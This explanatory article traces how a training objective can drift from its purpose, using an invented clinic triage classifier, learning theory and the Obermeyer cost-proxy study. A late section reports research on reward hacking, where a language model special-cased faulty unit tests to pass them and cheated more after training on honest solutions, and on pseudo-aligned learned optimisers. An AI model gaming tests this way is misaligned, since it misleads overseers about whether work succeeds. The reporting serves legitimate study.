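# How a training objective can diverge from the human values a task is meant to serve

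## The task, the labels and the number that training lowers

A training objective is the number that a program lowers while it fits a machine-learning model to data. People build these models to do things such as catch a disease early or get a worried patient an answer. A formula computes the number from stored records, so what people value about the task affects the model only as far as the records and the formula reflect it. A model can therefore do very well on its training objective and still serve people badly, even if the code has no bugs and the optimisation succeeds.

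A training objective can diverge from human values even in supervised learning, the simplest kind of machine learning, in which a program fits a model to examples that come with answers. The following invented example introduces the vocabulary.

### A clinic's inbox

A clinic has 10,000 patient messages in its queue, and 200 of them are urgent. Staff cannot read everything at once, so the clinic wants software that flags the urgent messages for someone to open first. The clinic trains a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, on an archive of past messages that staff marked "urgent" or "routine".

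Prevalence is the share of cases that belong to the class of interest, here 2%. Real services report higher shares, though they count different things. *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System* (Liu, Kaercher and colleagues, 2024) reports that at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, software trained on more than 20,000 nurse-annotated messages classified 7.6% of 4.7 million messages as "emergent". That figure includes the software's false alarms and leaves out any emergent messages it missed. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed each of 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The physicians marked 165 messages (8.25%) as containing a hazard, but the researchers had already screened out purely administrative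 messages, which raises the share.

The clinic goes from its purpose to a working classifier in several steps, and each step can lose part of what the clinic wants. The clinic first picks a true outcome that its purpose depends on. A recorded label stands in for that outcome, a loss scores predictions against the label, and a finite sample of past messages stands in for all future messages. A decision threshold then turns predictions into actions, and an evaluation metric summarizes how good those actions were.

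### From the purpose to a recorded label

The purpose is to see urgent patients in time. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) states much the same aim for software that sorts a clinician's inbox, which is that patients with greater medical needs should get attention sooner. A program cannot work on that aim directly. It needs a fact about each message, and the natural one is the true outcome, meaning whether the message was in fact urgent.

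Reducing the purpose to a yes-or-no true outcome can lose any detail about "in time" that a yes or no can't express. It treats an hour's delay and a day's delay alike, and it doesn't rank one urgent message above another. Gatto and colleagues object that sorting messages into urgent and non-urgent loses this ranking, so they train models to compare messages in pairs instead. They also concede that sorting by urgency alone could leave a mild complaint at the bottom of the inbox for days, when some health systems require a reply to every message within 72 hours. The purpose therefore includes more than urgency. "Urgent" is also loosely defined. The same researchers know of no accepted standard for it outside emergency medicine, and they note that clinicians' notions of it vary with specialty, experience and location.

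Even if the clinic settles on a definition, it still has to find out which past messages met it, and often nobody wrote that down. *Unseen Insights*, an analysis of patient messages in ophthalmology, could not verify how urgent any thread was because it had no link from the messages to appointments or charts. The clinic does have the mark that a staff member put on each message at the time. That mark is the recorded label, the value in the data that training uses.

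A recorded label can be wrong about the patient. If a nurse mistakes a man's chest pain for heartburn, his message goes into the archive as routine, and that label stays even if he is in intensive care by the evening. Such differences between recorded labels and true outcomes are called label noise, whether they are random or systematic.

Some of them probably do follow a pattern. Mitchell Tang of Columbia University, whose team analysed 3.6 million message threads, explains in Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Study Finds How Patients Write Their Messages May Affect Whether Their Doctor Responds* that nurses and medical assistants have to judge messages quickly and that writing style may sway them. According to epocrates' *Portal triage tracks prose style, not clinical need* (2026), a synopsis of the study, messages that greeted the clinician by name got a reply from that clinician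 38.7% of the time, against 25.7% for messages with no greeting. These figures measure who replied, not how urgent each message was labelled, and patients who greet their clinician by name may have different medical needs from other patients. Still, if a clinic took its labels from a routing process like this one, the archive would contain the pattern, and a classifier that fitted the archive well could reproduce it.

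Labels can also come from later in the correspondence. For most of their data, Gatto and colleagues had a language model read the clinician's reply and place the original message on a six-level scale. A patient whom the clinician sent to the emergency department counts as Level 1, and a patient who got self-care advice counts as Level 5. This makes it easy to produce many labels, and the researchers filtered out unclear cases. But each label is a model's classification of a clinician's advice, which puts it two steps away from the patient's actual condition. Such a label is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the one that matters. People tend to use proxies because they are convenient. For example, a hospital can record a patient's bill much more easily than how ill the patient was.

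### From the label to a number

Once it has labels, the clinic can start training. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for physicists, describes the standard ingredients, which apply unchanged to the clinic.

Each message first becomes a list of numbers called features, such as how often each word occurs and the patient's age. We call the features $x$ and the recorded label $y$, where $y = 1$ means urgent and $y = 0$ means routine. The model is a function $f$ with adjustable parameters. It takes $x$ and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the clinic reads as the probability that the message is urgent.

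The loss is the number that scores one prediction against one recorded label. The simplest version, zero-one loss, is 0 if the predicted class matches the label and 1 if it does not. Programs rarely train on it because a tiny change to the parameters usually changes no predicted class, so the loss stays the same and can't be used to work out which way to move them. A common replacement is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. If staff marked a message urgent and the model gave that label a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22, compared with 3.91 for a probability of 0.02.

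Training then works on the average of these scores over the $n$ messages in the archive:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $i$ runs over the archived messages. The program computes the average, changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Duarte and colleagues call the average the empirical risk, or training loss. The principle of choosing the model with the lowest empirical risk is empirical risk minimisation.

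The formula contains features, recorded labels and predictions, but no term for a patient who waits. Turning the task into a loss can leave out the consequences of an error. Log loss is 3.91 for an urgent message with a predicted probability of being urgent of 0.02, and it is also 3.91 for a routine message with a predicted probability of 0.98. A stroke and an infected toenail also carry the same weight if staff marked both urgent. A clinic can change this by adding weights to the loss, but it has to choose them.

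The average also covers only past messages, but the clinic needs the model to work on future ones. At 2% prevalence, a thousand archived messages contain about 20 urgent ones, which may not include a rare emergency. A flexible model can also overfit, which means it fits accidental patterns in the archive that will not recur. The usual check is to hold back some labelled messages as a test set and compute the average loss on them. Test loss is often higher than training loss, and a large gap is a sign of overfitting.

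A test set of this sort checks only whether the model matches the staff's labels on new messages. The same staff labeled the test messages under the same pressure, so if they habitually marked a certain kind of emergency as routine, a model that does the same will score well on both the training and test sets.

### From a probability to a decision

The classifier outputs a probability, but the clinic needs to know which messages to open first. The clinic therefore picks a decision threshold, $c$, and flags every message whose predicted probability is above $c$. It can then miss a case by treating an urgent message as routine (a false negative), or raise a false alarm by treating a routine message as urgent (a false positive). Lowering $c$ may reduce missed cases and never adds any, but it usually adds false alarms.

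A threshold can hide the difference between a borderline case and a clear one. With $c$ at 0.5, a message scored 0.49 and a message scored 0.001 both go unflagged. Training also doesn't determine the right value of $c$, which depends on how many false alarms the clinic would accept to avoid one missed case.

A sensible choice of threshold also depends on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 10 in every 100 messages with a predicted probability of 10% turn out to be urgent. Calibration is useful, but it doesn't ensure that a model can separate urgent messages from the rest. A model that gives every message in the clinic's queue a probability of 2% is perfectly calibrated, because 2% of the queue is urgent, but it gives a stroke the same probability as a request for a repeat prescription.

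### Two models and their accuracy

Two classifiers illustrate the last step, from decisions to an evaluation metric. Model A flags nothing, as happens whenever a model's predicted probabilities all stay below the threshold. The calibrated model that gives every message a probability of 2% is one example. Model B flags 760 messages, of which 160 are urgent and 600 are routine. These counts can use the true outcomes because the example is invented, whereas a real clinic could usually count only against recorded labels.

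| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages caught | 0 | 160 |
| Urgent messages missed | 200 | 40 |
| False alarms | 0 | 600 |
| Routine messages left unflagged | 9,800 | 9,200 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 93.6% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 80% |
| Precision | undefined | 21% |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Model A classifies the 9,800 routine messages correctly and the 200 urgent ones incorrectly, so its accuracy is 98%. Model B classifies 160 urgent and 9,200 routine messages correctly, 9,360 in all, so its accuracy is 93.6%. The average zero-one loss is 0.02 for A and 0.064 for B, so A is better by both measures even though it misses every urgent patient in the queue.

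Sensitivity, which many machine-learning writers call recall, is the share of urgent messages that the model catches. For B it is 160 out of 200, or 80%, and the 40 patients whom B misses are a real failing. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are urgent. It is undefined for A, which flags nothing. For B it is 160 out of 760, or 21%, so staff who work through B's flags will open nearly five messages for each urgent one they find. If they picked 760 messages at random instead, they would find only about 15 urgent ones on average.

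Some evaluation metrics, such as accuracy, don't distinguish between kinds of error. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that using accuracy amounts to assuming that a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad. If the clinic judged one missed case as bad as 20 false alarms, it would prefer B by a wide margin.

This problem is well known, and Google's developer documentation gives the same example with a class that appears 1% of the time, where a model that always predicts "negative" is 99% accurate "despite being useless". It also occurs with real data. By the counts that Basu and colleagues give for their 2,000 messages, a language model that caught 3 of the 165 hazards was 91.4% accurate, while a simple classifier that caught 160 was 16.5% accurate because it also flagged nearly everything else. Accuracy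 is still popular. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers at two of them, appearing in more than half of the papers. The third, a health conference, favoured a metric of how well a model ranks cases.

A clinic can also measure something closer to the task's purpose, such as how long urgent patients wait for an answer. A medical group in Southern California did this after setting its message classifier to tolerate more false alarms in the most serious categories. According to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*, the setting lowered the classifier's scores on standard metrics, while the time to answer an urgent message fell from 22 hours to 5. The group also set up a central team of clinicians to handle messages, so the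 software may account for only part of the drop.

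## What minimising an average loss guarantees, and what it leaves out

Training by empirical risk minimisation lowers the average loss on the messages in the clinic's archive, but the clinic wants a low average loss on future messages. In the late 1960s, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began developing a theory that gives conditions under which a low loss on the archive carries over to new messages. Both averages use recorded labels, so the theory can't guarantee anything about true outcomes.

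Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, give the usual formal statement. Assume that each message and its recorded label come independently from one fixed probability distribution $P$. The population risk $R(f)$ is a model's expected loss over $P$:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(y, f(x))\big]$$

Empirical risk minimisation picks the function with the lowest empirical risk, $\hat{R}_n(f)$, from a model class $\mathcal{F}$, the set of functions the model can represent. For any one function fixed in advance, the empirical risk converges to the risk on new messages as the archive grows. But training uses the archive to choose the function, so it can overfit. At the extreme, a lookup table of all the archived messages has zero training loss and is useless on a new message. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that if the class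 isn't too flexible for the amount of data, the two risks are close for every function in it at once, so the function that does best on the archive is also nearly the best in the class on new messages.

Hanselle and colleagues list three reasons why the method can still do badly. The data may be scarce, the labels may contain errors, and conditions may differ once people use the model. More messages from the same archive help with scarcity, but they don't correct a systematic labelling error or prepare the model for a change in the clinic.

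### What a model learns from log loss

Let $\eta$ be the probability that staff mark a message with features $x$ as urgent, and let $q$ be the model's output for that message. The expected log loss $C(q)$, its slope and its lowest point are:

$$C(q) = -\eta \ln q - (1-\eta)\ln(1-q)$$

$$C'(q) = \frac{q-\eta}{q(1-q)}$$

$$C'(q) < 0 \text{ for } q < \eta, \quad C'(q) > 0 \text{ for } q > \eta, \quad \text{so } C \text{ is lowest at } q = \eta$$

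The population risk is the average of $C$ over all messages, so a model that can give a different output for every $x$ reaches the lowest possible risk by always outputting $\eta$, the probability of the recorded label given that input. This property also makes log loss useful for evaluating predicted probabilities.

The derivation doesn't depend on what the label means. If the archive recorded which messages arrived on a Tuesday, the same three lines would give the probability that a message arrived on a Tuesday. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the clinic gets an excellent prediction of what its staff would have marked.

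Suppose 30% of the messages that describe chest discomfort as heartburn are in fact urgent. Staff mark a third of the urgent ones as urgent and all the other messages as routine, so $\eta$ is 0.10. The next table gives the expected log loss of two possible outputs for these messages.

| Model's output | Scored against the recorded label | Scored against the true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
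| 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The output of 0.30 is correct about the patients, but training will move the model towards 0.10, which has the lower loss on the labels. A larger archive would only bring the model closer to 0.10, and 0.10 would also score better on a test set with the same kind of labels. To correct the output, the clinic would have to know how often its staff mislabel such messages, which it can't learn from the labels alone.

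### Three errors that more resources can shrink

No real training run reaches the lowest possible risk. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, set out the standard way to divide up the shortfall, which learning theorists call the excess risk. It compares four functions:

- $f^*$ is the best function of any kind, which for log loss outputs $\eta$ everywhere.
- $f_{\mathcal{F}}$ is the function in the model class with the lowest population risk.
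- $f_n$ is the function in the class with the lowest empirical risk.
- $\hat{f}$ is the function that the training run actually produces.

$$R(\hat{f}) - R(f^*) = \underbrace{R(\hat{f}) - R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation error}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f_{\mathcal{F}})}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal{F}}) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}$$

In an invented example for the clinic, $f^*$ has an expected log loss of 0.060, which isn't zero because nobody can predict every label from the text of a message. The best logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted word counts, has a loss of 0.070, so the approximation error is 0.010. Because the archive is finite, the logistic regression that fits it best has a loss of 0.078 on new messages, so the estimation error is 0.008. The program stops a little early and returns a model with a loss of 0.080, so the optimisation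 error is 0.002. The three errors add up to a total excess risk of 0.020.

A larger model class reduces the approximation error, but it can raise the estimation error if the archive stays the same size. More messages reduce the estimation error, and more computing time usually reduces the optimisation error. The optimisation error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues write that all three errors are at least zero. This happens when stopping early leaves a model with a higher loss on the archive but a lower one on new messages. The total still can't fall below zero, because no model has a lower expected loss than $f^*$.

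If the clinic had unlimited messages, model size and computing time, and all three errors vanished, it would have $f^*$, whose output for the heartburn messages is still 0.10. Scored against true outcomes, that output is 0.15 worse than the correct one, and no term in the decomposition includes this gap. The gap depends on how staff assign labels, so the clinic can reduce it only by getting better labels or changing what it records.

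Maier and colleagues make the same point about developers' intentions in general. Without further assumptions, a model can fall arbitrarily far short of its purpose even when its excess risk is tightly bounded and its loss is nearly perfect. They connect this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The mathematics allows a large shortfall but doesn't show that one will occur. The clinic's labels do carry information about urgency, so a low loss on them is still useful.

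### Why programs minimise a substitute for the error count

Zero-one loss is a poor guide for training because small changes to the parameters usually leave it unchanged. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, adds that minimising such a loss can also be computationally hard. Programs can instead minimise a substitute, such as log loss, which theorists call a surrogate loss.

To compare surrogates, suppose the model outputs a score $s$ that can be any number, with a positive score meaning urgent. The labels are recoded as $+1$ for urgent and $-1$ for not urgent. The margin $m$ is the label times the score, so it is positive when the classification matches the label. Log loss becomes $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. Hinge loss, which another family of classifiers uses, is $\max(0, 1-m)$. Both are large when the model is confidently wrong and shrink as the margin grows, so a program can compute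 which way to move the parameters.

In 2006, Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe published the main result on when a surrogate loss can safely replace the error rate. If a surrogate is convex, meaning its curve never bends downwards, and has a well-defined negative slope at a margin of zero, then driving its risk to the minimum also drives the error rate to its own minimum, for every possible distribution. Log loss and hinge loss both have this property, which theorists call Bayes-consistency.

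The error rate in the theorem counts disagreements with the recorded label and weights both kinds of error equally. A classifier minimises it by flagging a message only when the probability of an urgent label is above one half. If no message in the clinic's queue has a probability that high, the best possible classifier flags nothing, and the theorem guarantees convergence to the error rate of Model A, which missed all 200 urgent patients. Minimising hinge loss also produces this classifier, because the minimiser depends only on whether the probability is above or below one half. Minimising log loss estimates the probability itself, so the clinic can still choose a lower threshold.

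The theory also limits the excess error rate when the excess loss is above zero. For hinge loss, the excess error rate is no larger than the excess hinge loss. For log loss, it is at most the square root of twice the excess log loss. The invented training run above had an excess log loss of 0.020, so its error rate could be up to 0.20 above the best possible. The error rates of models A and B differ by only 0.044, so the bound is too loose to distinguish between them. The bound describes the worst case over all distributions, and a particular model's excess error rate will often be much lower.

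Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, address this weakness of smooth losses with a loss that is a straight line for margins between $-1$ and $1$ and a smooth curve on either side. They prove a bound proportional to the excess loss, as with hinge loss, and the loss remains smooth enough for fast optimisation. On a standard set of small photographs with partly corrupted labels, they report a 2.6% improvement over the usual log loss.

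### When the best function is outside the model class

Bayes-consistency assumes that training can choose among all functions. In practice, training searches a limited class of functions, and minimising a consistent surrogate within that class can produce a bad classifier. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Multi-Label Learning* (2026) notes that the property is also purely asymptotic, so it doesn't guarantee how fast the error rate falls.

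In a toy example, a model is trained on 100 cases with a single feature $x$. In 80 of them $x = 1$ and the label is positive, and in the other 20 $x = 10$ and the label is negative. The model's score is $wx$, where $w$ is the only adjustable number. Any positive $w$ classifies the 80 cases correctly and the 20 incorrectly, and any negative $w$ does the opposite, so the lowest error rate this model can achieve is 20%.

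Log loss is lowest at about $w = -0.13$, where the model misclassifies 80% of the cases. The 20 negative cases have a feature value ten times as large, so a positive $w$ gives them large wrong scores, which log loss penalises heavily. Although the optimisation succeeded and the labels were perfect, the resulting model makes four times as many errors as another model in the same class. An unrestricted model would have made no errors.

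Pranjal Awasthi, Anqi Mao, Mehryar Mohri and Yutao Zhong introduced a kind of guarantee in 2022 that takes the model class into account, which they call an $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound ($\mathcal{H}$ is their symbol for the class, here written $\mathcal{F}$). In the form that Mohri and Zhong use, it reads:

$$R_{01}(f) - R_{01}^{*}(\mathcal{F}) + M_{01}(\mathcal{F}) \;\le\; \Gamma\big(R_{s}(f) - R_{s}^{*}(\mathcal{F}) + M_{s}(\mathcal{F})\big)$$

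Here $R_{01}$ is the error rate, $R_s$ is the surrogate risk, and a star marks the lowest value within the class. $\Gamma$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero, such as the square root in the bound for log loss. $M$ is the minimizability gap, which is the difference between the lowest loss a single function in the class can achieve and the loss if the best function could be chosen separately for each input.

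In the toy example, choosing $w$ separately for the two values of $x$ could bring the log loss arbitrarily close to zero, but the best single $w$ has a loss of 0.66, so the gap $M_s$ is 0.66. Even with perfect optimisation, the right-hand side of the bound is the square root of 1.32, or about 1.15. The left-hand side reduces to the error rate, which can't exceed 1, so the bound rules out no error rate. Mohri and Zhong's new loss has a better $\Gamma$, but its bound also contains a minimizability gap.

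The choice of class also seems to matter in practice. Zhong cites experiments by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio in which losses that were suited to a particular class, but not Bayes-consistent, did significantly better than a Bayes-consistent loss. This gives the clinic a reason to try more than one loss and compare the resulting classifiers on the errors it cares about.

### Every message has the same weight

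Because every archived message counts equally in the average, small improvements on many routine messages can outweigh large losses on a few urgent ones.

Suppose a set of 10,000 correctly labelled messages contains 200 urgent ones, to which a model gives a probability of 0.30 of being urgent, and 9,800 routine ones, to which it gives 0.02. A change to the parameters lowers these probabilities to 0.20 and 0.01. The log loss rises by 0.41 on each urgent message, which adds 81 to the total loss. It falls by only 0.010 on each routine message, but there are 9,800 of them, so the total falls by 99. The average loss therefore falls by 0.0018, and training will make the change even though it lowers the probability given to every urgent message.

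The clinic can multiply each term of the sum by a weight. If an urgent message counts 20 times as much as a routine one, the same change adds about 1,620 to the sum and subtracts 99, so training will avoid it. Weights also change the function that minimises the loss, so the clinic can no longer read the output directly as a probability. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) offers what it describes as the first class-specific consistency bound for a cost-weighted surrogate, which relates the weighted surrogate to a weighted error count.

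A clinic could also weight groups of patients. Hanselle and colleagues describe fixed group weights and a stricter method, group distributionally robust optimisation, which lowers the loss of whichever predefined group is doing worst. Both methods can protect only groups that someone has defined. In the paper's experiments on images and human preference data, the best robustness method varied with the task, the target metric and the validation data.

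### Equal scores and different behaviour

An average loss may also fail to determine which of several models training will produce. Model B caught 160 of the 200 urgent messages and raised 600 false alarms. The clinic's after-hours form might add the line "Sent after hours" to each message. If exactly 160 of every 200 urgent messages and 600 of every 9,800 routine ones in the archive came through this form, a rule that flagged every message with that line would have the same accuracy, sensitivity and precision as Model B. Testing on messages from the same period could not distinguish them.

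If the clinic then drops the line from the form, Model B performs as before, assuming it relies on symptoms, but the after-hours rule flags nothing, just like Model A. If the clinic instead opens the form at all hours, the rule flags all 10,000 messages.

When the training data leave several such models equally good, machine-learning researchers call the task underspecified. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data but has no stable connection to what people care about. Maier and colleagues describe an image model that learned to associate insects with leafy backgrounds and may fail on an insect against a different background. They also cite research suggesting that neural networks favour simple patterns, which would make shortcuts more likely. A single fixed line of text, for example, is a simpler pattern than the many ways patients describe a stroke.

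More data of the same kind won't remove the problem. The log-loss result determines the best output only for inputs that occur under $P$. If no one in the archive's period sent an after-hours message without the line, the loss contains no term for such a message. With unlimited data from that period, the best model would use both the symptoms and the line, because both help to predict the label. It would be more accurate than Model B on the old form but could still get worse when the form changed. It would help to add data in which the line and urgency vary separately, such as copies of the messages with the line removed.

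### Outer and inner alignment

AI safety researchers use a related distinction, between outer and inner alignment, for more capable systems. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers models that are themselves optimisers, searching through possible actions or plans for ones that score highly on some internal objective. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means that the model's internal objective matches the training objective.

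Hubinger and colleagues describe a program that learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and training can't distinguish between them. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a program with the second objective would navigate skilfully to the wrong place. They call such a program pseudo-aligned.

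The clinic's classifier has an outer alignment problem, since low log loss on staff labels isn't the same as seeing urgent patients in time. Strictly speaking, it has no inner alignment problem, because it maps a message to a probability without searching for anything. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers in general aren't optimisers either. The after-hours rule fails for the same reason as the maze program, but it has no goal. Maier and colleagues use "inner misalignment" more loosely, for any difference between the best possible function and the trained one, so each use of the term needs a definition.

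### Does a loss have to express what people want?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects the assumption behind both terms. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), he argues that a loss is a tool for shaping a model and compares it to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws in themselves, but rewarding them leads towards the behaviour the trainer wants.

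Turner also thinks the two-step plan is needlessly dangerous. If developers write a scoring rule and then build a system whose goal is a high score, the system has a reason to look for mistakes in the rule, and nobody knows how to write a rule without mistakes for a real-world task. He adds that people don't simply pursue whatever activates the reward circuits in their brains, yet they are the only known source of human values. An imagined opponent in his essay replies that AI needn't develop as people do. Turner agrees that there are important differences and treats the comparison as only modest evidence.

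Some of the disagreement is about how strong the original claim was. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, told Turner that a reward needn't capture human interests exactly. The two need only correlate in the situations a system can reach, so long as the system can't predict where they differ. Hubinger has since said that his group's biggest mistake in framing the terms was to assume one particular plan, which is to find an aligned loss and then a model that optimises it. Turner agrees that it is generally better to reward good actions than bad ones, and that rewarding the win works well for chess, where a program can check who won.

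The clinic's case supports part of Turner's argument, that the loss doesn't have to contain the whole purpose. Log loss has no term for a patient who waits, but it can still produce good probabilities, and the clinic can account for the harm of waiting afterwards when it sets its threshold. However, the derivation shows that with plentiful data and a flexible model, minimising log loss gives the probability of the recorded label. The heartburn messages therefore still get 0.10 rather than 0.30, even if we think of the loss as a tool. Turner's argument is stronger where the data don't settle the model's behaviour, because the order of training, the model's starting point and other details then help determine the result.

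Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested whether good outcomes in training are enough in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, programming problems with one incorrect test case each. A program could pass that test only by cheating, for example by returning the wrong expected answer for that one input. When instructed to pass the tests even if this required cheating, the model cheated 28% of the time. The researchers then kept only honest solutions and checked many of them by hand, leaving 146 training examples.

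The model cheated less after training on these examples with the instruction still in place. After training on them without the instruction, it cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind, even though every solution it had trained on was honest. The examples also contained the model's written reasoning. In half of these passages the model mentioned the test cases, and in 32% it said it intended to pass them.

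The result supports Turner's view that the quality of the final answers doesn't determine what a model learns. It also fits the log-loss result, because this kind of training scores every word of an example, including the reasoning, and only the final answers had perfect labels. The researchers didn't train on the answers alone, which would have helped to tell the two explanations apart, and they tested essentially one coding task. The same examples raised cheating in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. The researchers say that the training and test problems matched, so this isn't a case of underspecification like the maze.

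A small experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) kept the grading fixed and changed only the instructions during training. It split 3,372 instructions between training and evaluation and rewarded replies that were both playful and brief. With neutral instructions, the model picked up both traits. When the training instructions explicitly asked for brevity, the model was later almost as playful under neutral instructions but showed almost none of the brevity. A separate paper with the same main title, also from 2025, found a limit to the method. It trained models on insecure code while telling them to be malicious, and the models then behaved well under ordinary instructions. But telling them "You are evil" brought the bad behaviour back fairly easily, and an instruction that merely mentioned writing code also brought it back to some degree.

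## When the recorded outcome is not the one that matters

The clinic's model gives the heartburn messages a probability of 0.10 because staff mark only 10% of them as urgent, although 30% are. This gap comes from the label, which the clinic chooses before training starts.

### Choosing a label is a kind of measurement

Social scientists have long studied things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or political ideology. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to machine learning. It calls the unobservable thing a construct, and the assumptions that link it to observable data a measurement model. For example, someone who uses income to measure socioeconomic status assumes that the two rise and fall together. That assumption fails for a wealthy artist with a small income.

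Even height requires assumptions. If $h$ is a person's height and $\epsilon_n$ is the error in the $n$th measurement, the recorded value is

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

A good ruler's errors average out to zero, so the mean of many readings approaches $h$. Jacobs and Wallach contrast this with the heights people report on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Collecting more profiles doesn't remove this error. The heartburn labels have this kind of systematic error.

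Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, point out that anyone who trains on a convenient label has adopted a measurement model, even if they never wrote it down. They divide the work into a measurement step, in which developers decide how to approximate the true outcome from stored data, and a prediction step, in which developers train a model to predict that approximation. Evaluating the model on a test set checks only the prediction step. The paper's table of published methods includes five that assume the label and the true outcome are the same.

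Guerdan and colleagues also recommend a thought experiment called the oracle test, which Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues proposed for child-welfare software. Developers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry them. A model that perfectly predicted the clinic staff's marks would still miss two thirds of the urgent heartburn messages.

The clinic could choose a different label, but every candidate depends on something besides urgency.

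| Possible label | What else it depends on |
|---|---|
| A staff member marked the message urgent | How hurried the staff were and how the patient writes |
| A clinician sent the patient to the emergency department | Whether the clinician read the message in time, and how cautious the clinician is |
| The patient went to an emergency department within two days | Distance, insurance, and whether the clinic had already helped |
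| The cost of the patient's care over the next month | Access to care, prices and earlier illnesses |

Jacobs and Wallach describe two groups of checks for the choice of what to measure, reliability and construct validity. Reliability is whether measuring the same input again gives a similar result. They describe a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching can hardly have changed that much. Construct validity is whether the measurements mean what people take them to mean, and it is always a matter of degree.

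"Measurement and Fairness" lists seven aspects of validity. Measurements should look plausible (face validity) and cover all of the construct and nothing else (content validity). They should agree with established measures of the same construct (convergent validity) without tracking a different one (discriminant validity). They should predict related facts that weren't used to produce them (predictive validity) and support what researchers already have reason to believe about the construct (hypothesis validity). The seventh aspect, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people use the measurements.

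The clinic can run several of these checks. The urgent marks would have poor predictive validity if patients whose messages received them were no more likely to end up in hospital than other patients, and poor discriminant validity if the marks followed the patient's writing style. Agreement with another clinic's marks would prove little if staff there were just as rushed. Jacobs and Wallach make this point about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. It counts a new arrest as a new offence, so its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that rely on arrests. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the same framework to examine language models as judges, so the checks also suit labels that a language model produces, like the ones Gatto and colleagues took from clinicians' replies.

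### Medical costs in place of medical need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of a badly chosen label. It examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to roughly 200 million people a year.

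Such a programme is meant to help the patients who would benefit most. Past records do not show that benefit, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The algorithm then uses cost as a proxy for need. It takes a year of insurance claims, leaves out race, and predicts the patient's total medical spending in the following year. This label therefore tracks the intended outcome only if spending reflects need and the patients with the greatest needs benefit most.

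Outside researchers rarely see what a commercial algorithm predicts, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective. They also had the medical records of the patients it scored, 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, so they could check the scores against both costs and health.

The scores predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost \$5,147 and White patients \$4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were \$35,541 and \$34,059. An auditor who looked only at cost, the recorded label, would have found little sign of racial bias.

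Black patients were, however, sicker than White patients with the same score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. These readings are useful evidence because they don't depend on how a doctor coded a diagnosis, although they exist only for patients who were tested.

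This happened because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost \$1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other possible barriers to care, including transport, jobs, childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. A better-trained model would not have removed the bias because, with such a gap in spending, they write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

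To measure the effect of this, the researchers simulated a selection without the gap in health. They repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient just above the 97th-percentile cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses during the year, which no algorithm could know in advance, so 46.5% indicates the size of the disparity and isn't a forecast of what a better label would achieve.

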